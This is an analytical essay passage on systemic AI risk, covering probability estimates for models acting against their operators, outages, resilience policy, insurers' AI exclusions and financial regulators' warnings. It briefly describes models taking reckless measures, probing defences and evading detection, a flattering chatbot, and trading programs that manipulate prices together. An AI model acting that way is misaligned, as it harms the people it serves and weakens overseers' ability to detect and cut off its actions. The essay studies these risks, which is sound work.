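Testing copies of the model in realistic offices would be more informative. Suppose the copies would be seen acting against their operators with a probability of 60% if H is true and 20% if it is false, since an artificial test can mislead. Seeing them do so would raise the probability of H from 5% to about 14%.

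Outages can shift the probability of a different claim just as strongly. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that many critical services cannot cope when a shared component fails. If a day like 19 July 2024 has a probability of 80% when this claim is true and 20% when it is false, that day raises the claim's probability to 80%.

The outages are slightly more relevant to H if they reveal carelessness. CrowdStrike, a security company with control over millions of machines, released a file without first loading it into a real sensor. If AI developers are equally careless, they may miss a dangerous disposition. If the probability of the outages were 90% with H true and 80% with H false, they would raise P(H) from 5% to 5.6%. There is more direct evidence of how AI developers behave, such as OpenAI's decision to release a flattering version of GPT-4o after testers felt something was off.

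A quiet year is also only weak evidence against H. If a model with such a disposition had a 10% chance of revealing it publicly in any year, a year without an incident would lower the probability of H from 5% to about 4.5%.

Outages can still change how much the risk matters, because expected harm is the probability of the failure multiplied by the damage it would do. If the CrowdStrike outage convinces someone that the damage would be twice as large as they had thought, their estimate of the expected harm doubles even though the probability has not changed.

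In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general warned of a potential threat to the financial system and critical infrastructure, using evidence that does concern dispositions. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) reports that they cited the attack on Hugging Face and admissions by Anthropic and Meta about their own agents. They said that training models by rewarding them for reaching goals leads the models to take reckless measures. If they are right, models from several companies could share this disposition, and switching providers would offer less protection.

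### The case for resilience

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the CrowdStrike outage a case study in systemic risk. He argued that if any part of a system goes wrong, even with hostile intent, it should not bring down the rest. Engineers can follow this advice without knowing how likely a model is to misbehave.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a wider policy of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades and recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks. The controls they discuss include circuit breakers, which halt a system when something goes wrong, and least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. They oppose policies that keep powerful models in a few hands, because these create single points of failure.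 They also argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Restricting the number of models would strengthen the first premise, but having more models increases a different risk. Suppose each developer independently has a 2% chance of producing a model that could cause a catastrophe by itself. With one developer, the chance of at least one such model is 2%. With ten, it is about 18%. Variety is therefore a good defence if a catastrophe requires many systems to fail together, but it makes catastrophe more likely if one system is enough.

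Past outages support the case for resilience, but they also show that a safeguard against one kind of failure may not work against another. Load shedding could have prevented the 2003 blackout whatever had caused the overload, but it could not correct the high voltage in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Similarly, a hospital that has prepared for a model that stops responding may not be ready for one that gives plausible but wrong doses.

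Narayanan and Kapoor have since broadened their position. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up to the essay, acknowledges that they should have said more clearly that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks. On preparing for catastrophic risks, slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, conclude that "we have work to do but we’re on track".

A reply by oliviahelens, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), concedes that the view of AI as normal technology may be more right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Whether the inference from outages holds depends on the narrower question of how AI models fail. Resilience protects well against models that stop working, but only partly against models that make mistakes. If a model looks for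 gaps in the defences, how much resilience helps depends on whether people can detect the model's actions and cut off its access in time.

### Why insurers are leaving AI out

Insurers have a particular reason to fear shared faults. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year, and the chance of more than 150 is less than one in 100,000. It can therefore cover its claims in nearly every year with $150 million.

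Now suppose all the claims depend on one fault in one model, and that fault also has a 1% chance of appearing each year. The average is still 100 claims a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and face 10,000 claims, or $10 billion, in a year when the fault appeared. Spreading risk over many customers doesn't work when they all have losses at the same time.

In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding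 coverage for it. She also estimates that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If she is right, insurers can't reduce the risk much by requiring the usual precautions.

Not all insurers have excluded AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that the market is split and that most insurers' policies do not mention AI, so coverage could be disputed after a loss. In *Arising Out of AI?*, published in the December issue of Insurance Journal, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions too.

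The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM list an outage at a critical AI provider as one of four loss scenarios. They say each scenario involves different policies, but Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that they do not say which.

AI developers face the same limit. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

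Insurers avoid risks for which they have too few past claims to set a price, so an exclusion does not show that an insurer considers a catastrophe likely. A broad exclusion also removes coverage for ordinary mistakes by one customer's model, not only for simultaneous failures. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) worries about the effect on the economy and proposes four policies to build an AI insurance market. If exclusions slow adoption, they would also limit dependence on shared models, but the firms that do adopt AI would have to bear their own losses.

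### What financial regulators fear

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the British financial system, has warned that many AI agents responding to similar information could move deposits and investments so quickly that banks and regulators have little time to react. According to Business Quarter, the committee thinks this could happen even if every agent worked as intended. For example, a thousand agents could each sensibly decide to withdraw money from a weak bank and together cause a run on it. The five-step argument therefore leaves out one way many AI systems could do harm together.

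The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 says that shared technologies and providers are deepening the connections between financial institutions. It adds that recent incidents have shown how hard AI agents are to control, both individually and when they interact. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee thinks firms still make only limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. It wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority, which is easier than adding them once firms depend on the agents.

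Regulators are also looking for better evidence. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes a group of public and private organisations studying concentration among outside model providers. In Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements use simulated markets to study AI agents acting as portfolio managers. Such experiments can reveal behaviour that no outage record contains. Phoenix mentions one from the Wharton business school, in which trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to one another.

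According to EconoTimes, the ECB paper recommends that regulators learn more about how firms use AI, supervise the most important suppliers more closely, and update the safeguards that protect markets. In the United States, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies spent the year leaving agentic AI out of their guidance. The attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach.
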